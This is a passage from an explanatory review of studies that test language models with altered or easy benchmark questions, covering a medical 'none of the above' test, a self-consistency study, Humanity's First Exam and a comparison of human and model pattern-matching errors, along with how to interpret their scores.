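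The format also makes the scores hard to interpret. "None of the other answers" was correct for all 68 changed questions, so a model could have scored 100% without any medical knowledge by always choosing it, or done badly despite knowing medicine because it tended to avoid that option. Models could have learned to avoid it from skewed data, if it is usually wrong in the exams they train on. Adding the same option to questions where it is wrong would have distinguished a reluctance to choose it from a failure to reason about the patient.

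The test therefore shows that these models' high scores depended partly on the right answer being listed. It is weaker evidence that they could not reason about medicine. Doctors do not get a list of options with each patient, so a model's ability to reject every option still matters, but open-ended questions would measure it more directly.

### Models that write the changed question themselves

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, had ten models make a similar change themselves. Most of the models were newer, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that none of the original options was correct, added "None of the above", and then solved the new question in a separate request. In the paper's example, "What is 3 + 5?" becomes "What is 3 + 15?", but the numerical options are still close to 8.

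With five options, a model that guesses will choose "None of the above" a fifth of the time. Mancoridis and Hitzig corrected for this with the formula

adjusted score = (*C* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

where *C* is the share of cases in which the model chose the intended option and *c* is the share expected from guessing. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.71, which means it chose "None of the above" about 77% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, or about 30% of the time, although the researchers counted only questions that it had answered correctly in their original form.

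These scores have standard errors of about 0.15, which suggests that each is based on only about a dozen questions. But the gap between the two models is large, and GPT-5.2 is the newer one, so the results don't suggest that new releases are eliminating the problem.

The failures are harder to interpret. In Bedi and colleagues' test, a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct, but nobody did so here. If GPT-5.2 rewrote a question badly and left one of the original options correct, not choosing "None of the above" was right. The researchers checked whether a sample of the rewritten material followed the formatting instructions, but deliberately did not check whether its content was correct. A low score can therefore result from poor question writing, poor solving or both.

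This matters less for the study's purpose. Mancoridis and Hitzig wanted to know whether a model applies a concept the same way when it produces something and when it later checks it, as when a programming assistant reviews its own code. "None of the above" was one of 12 such tests. In another, a model gave an example of a concept and then judged whether the example was valid.

Models with higher overall consistency, meaning that they agreed with themselves more, repeated more of the medical mistakes in a collection that doctors had confirmed, even after the researchers allowed for the models' MedQA scores. They estimated that a consistency score 0.2 higher went with about 25% higher odds of a mistake.

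That "dilemma" rests on differences among only ten models, and it largely disappeared in comparisons of medical concepts within the same model. It also depended heavily on one test, in which a model had to flag its own explanation as incomplete. A model that fails to flag its incomplete explanations might well leave out a safety warning too. The result is a good reason not to treat a model's agreement with itself as proof that it is right, but it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it less safe.

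### Easy questions, repeated

The economics and medical problems are difficult even for educated people. Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, has questions that are very easy for people. One question is how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

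The researchers started with failures that had spread on social media, but wrote new questions to avoid contamination. They have published only about a fifth of the test. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four. Each group has an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, at 92.4%, and the least consistent of the five scored 80.5%.

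This fall reflects occasional slips more than missing skills. Each of the five models solved at least one version of every problem when it had four chances. Random errors at these rates would also produce consistency scores between 85% and 92%, close to what the five models achieved. The slips are still a problem for a user who needs every answer to be right.

Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a problem at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, and it was much larger for smaller models. This suggests that easy answers become more reliable as models get stronger, although the test doesn't follow the same model over time.

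The researchers chose questions in a way that makes the models look somewhat worse than they are in ordinary use. In May and June 2026, they tried each original question four times on five models of the time, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one model made a mistake. They also selected questions for "shock value", meaning a failure would look absurd. So a 3% error rate on this test does not mean a model gets 3% of all easy questions wrong.

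Of the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception. That share depends partly on how many questions include a picture, but extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, which also points to vision as a weak spot. The smaller benefit would make sense if the model misread the picture, because more reasoning can't recover a colour it got wrong.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate test with 2,876 questions on seven kinds of visual task, also found consistent weaknesses. The paper established that people could solve the tasks, and it did so without using models' results, so selecting questions that models had failed can't explain the weaknesses. It also notes that a wrong answer doesn't show why the model failed.

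### People make some of the same mistakes

Researchers who test with changed questions often assume that someone who understands a problem will still solve it after a small change. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested that assumption in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, using 142 people, 46 language models, and short scenes from everyday life, each with two possible endings.

In one scene, a bowl of soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove. Nearly all the people and models concluded that the soup would get warmer. In another version, the soup is on the table. Turning on the stove should not heat it, so the intended answer is that it gets colder. With that one word changed, both people and models often answered wrongly. Yet both did well when they were told that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove and had to fill in where it was, which requires the same knowledge.

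People chose the intended ending 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better with directions involving distant cities than with the same directions involving nearby objects such as paintings. The model that most resembled people, Gemma 4 12B, did worse on much the same types of question as they did (a correlation of 0.89).

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the human errors. When a second group of 70 people later revisited the questions they had got wrong, they tended to repeat their mistakes, and some even justified them.

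Some of these "mistakes" may be reasonable, though. A person who reads that Ali turned on the stove may assume that Ali was about to heat the soup, since there would otherwise be little reason to mention the stove. In ordinary conversation, people expect the details they hear to be relevant. The same expectation could help explain why red herrings work in exams, where someone has included an irrelevant detail on purpose.

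More capable models made fewer of these mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 chose the intended ending 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, both well above the human average. Their pattern of answers also resembled people's less closely than Gemma's did. How closely a model resembles people therefore seems to depend on how capable it is rather than how new, since both models came out before Gemma 4.

Studdiford and Lupyan also found neurons in the models that responded to particular content, such as soup or a painting, and others that responded to the structure of the situation. Disturbing the content neurons did more to make the models' answers less like people's. The researchers conclude that everyday reasoning relies heavily on pattern matching in both people and models. For people, this is an inference from their answers, since nobody can disturb their neurons in the same way.

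If people who understand how stoves work can go wrong when one word changes, a model's failure after a similar change does not prove that it has no understanding of the subject. But a model's mistakes about medicine or economics should be compared with those of trained doctors and economists, not with people's mistakes about soup. Giving Akimitsu's problems to graduate students, with and without the red herrings, would show how much of the 12-point drop is specific to language models.
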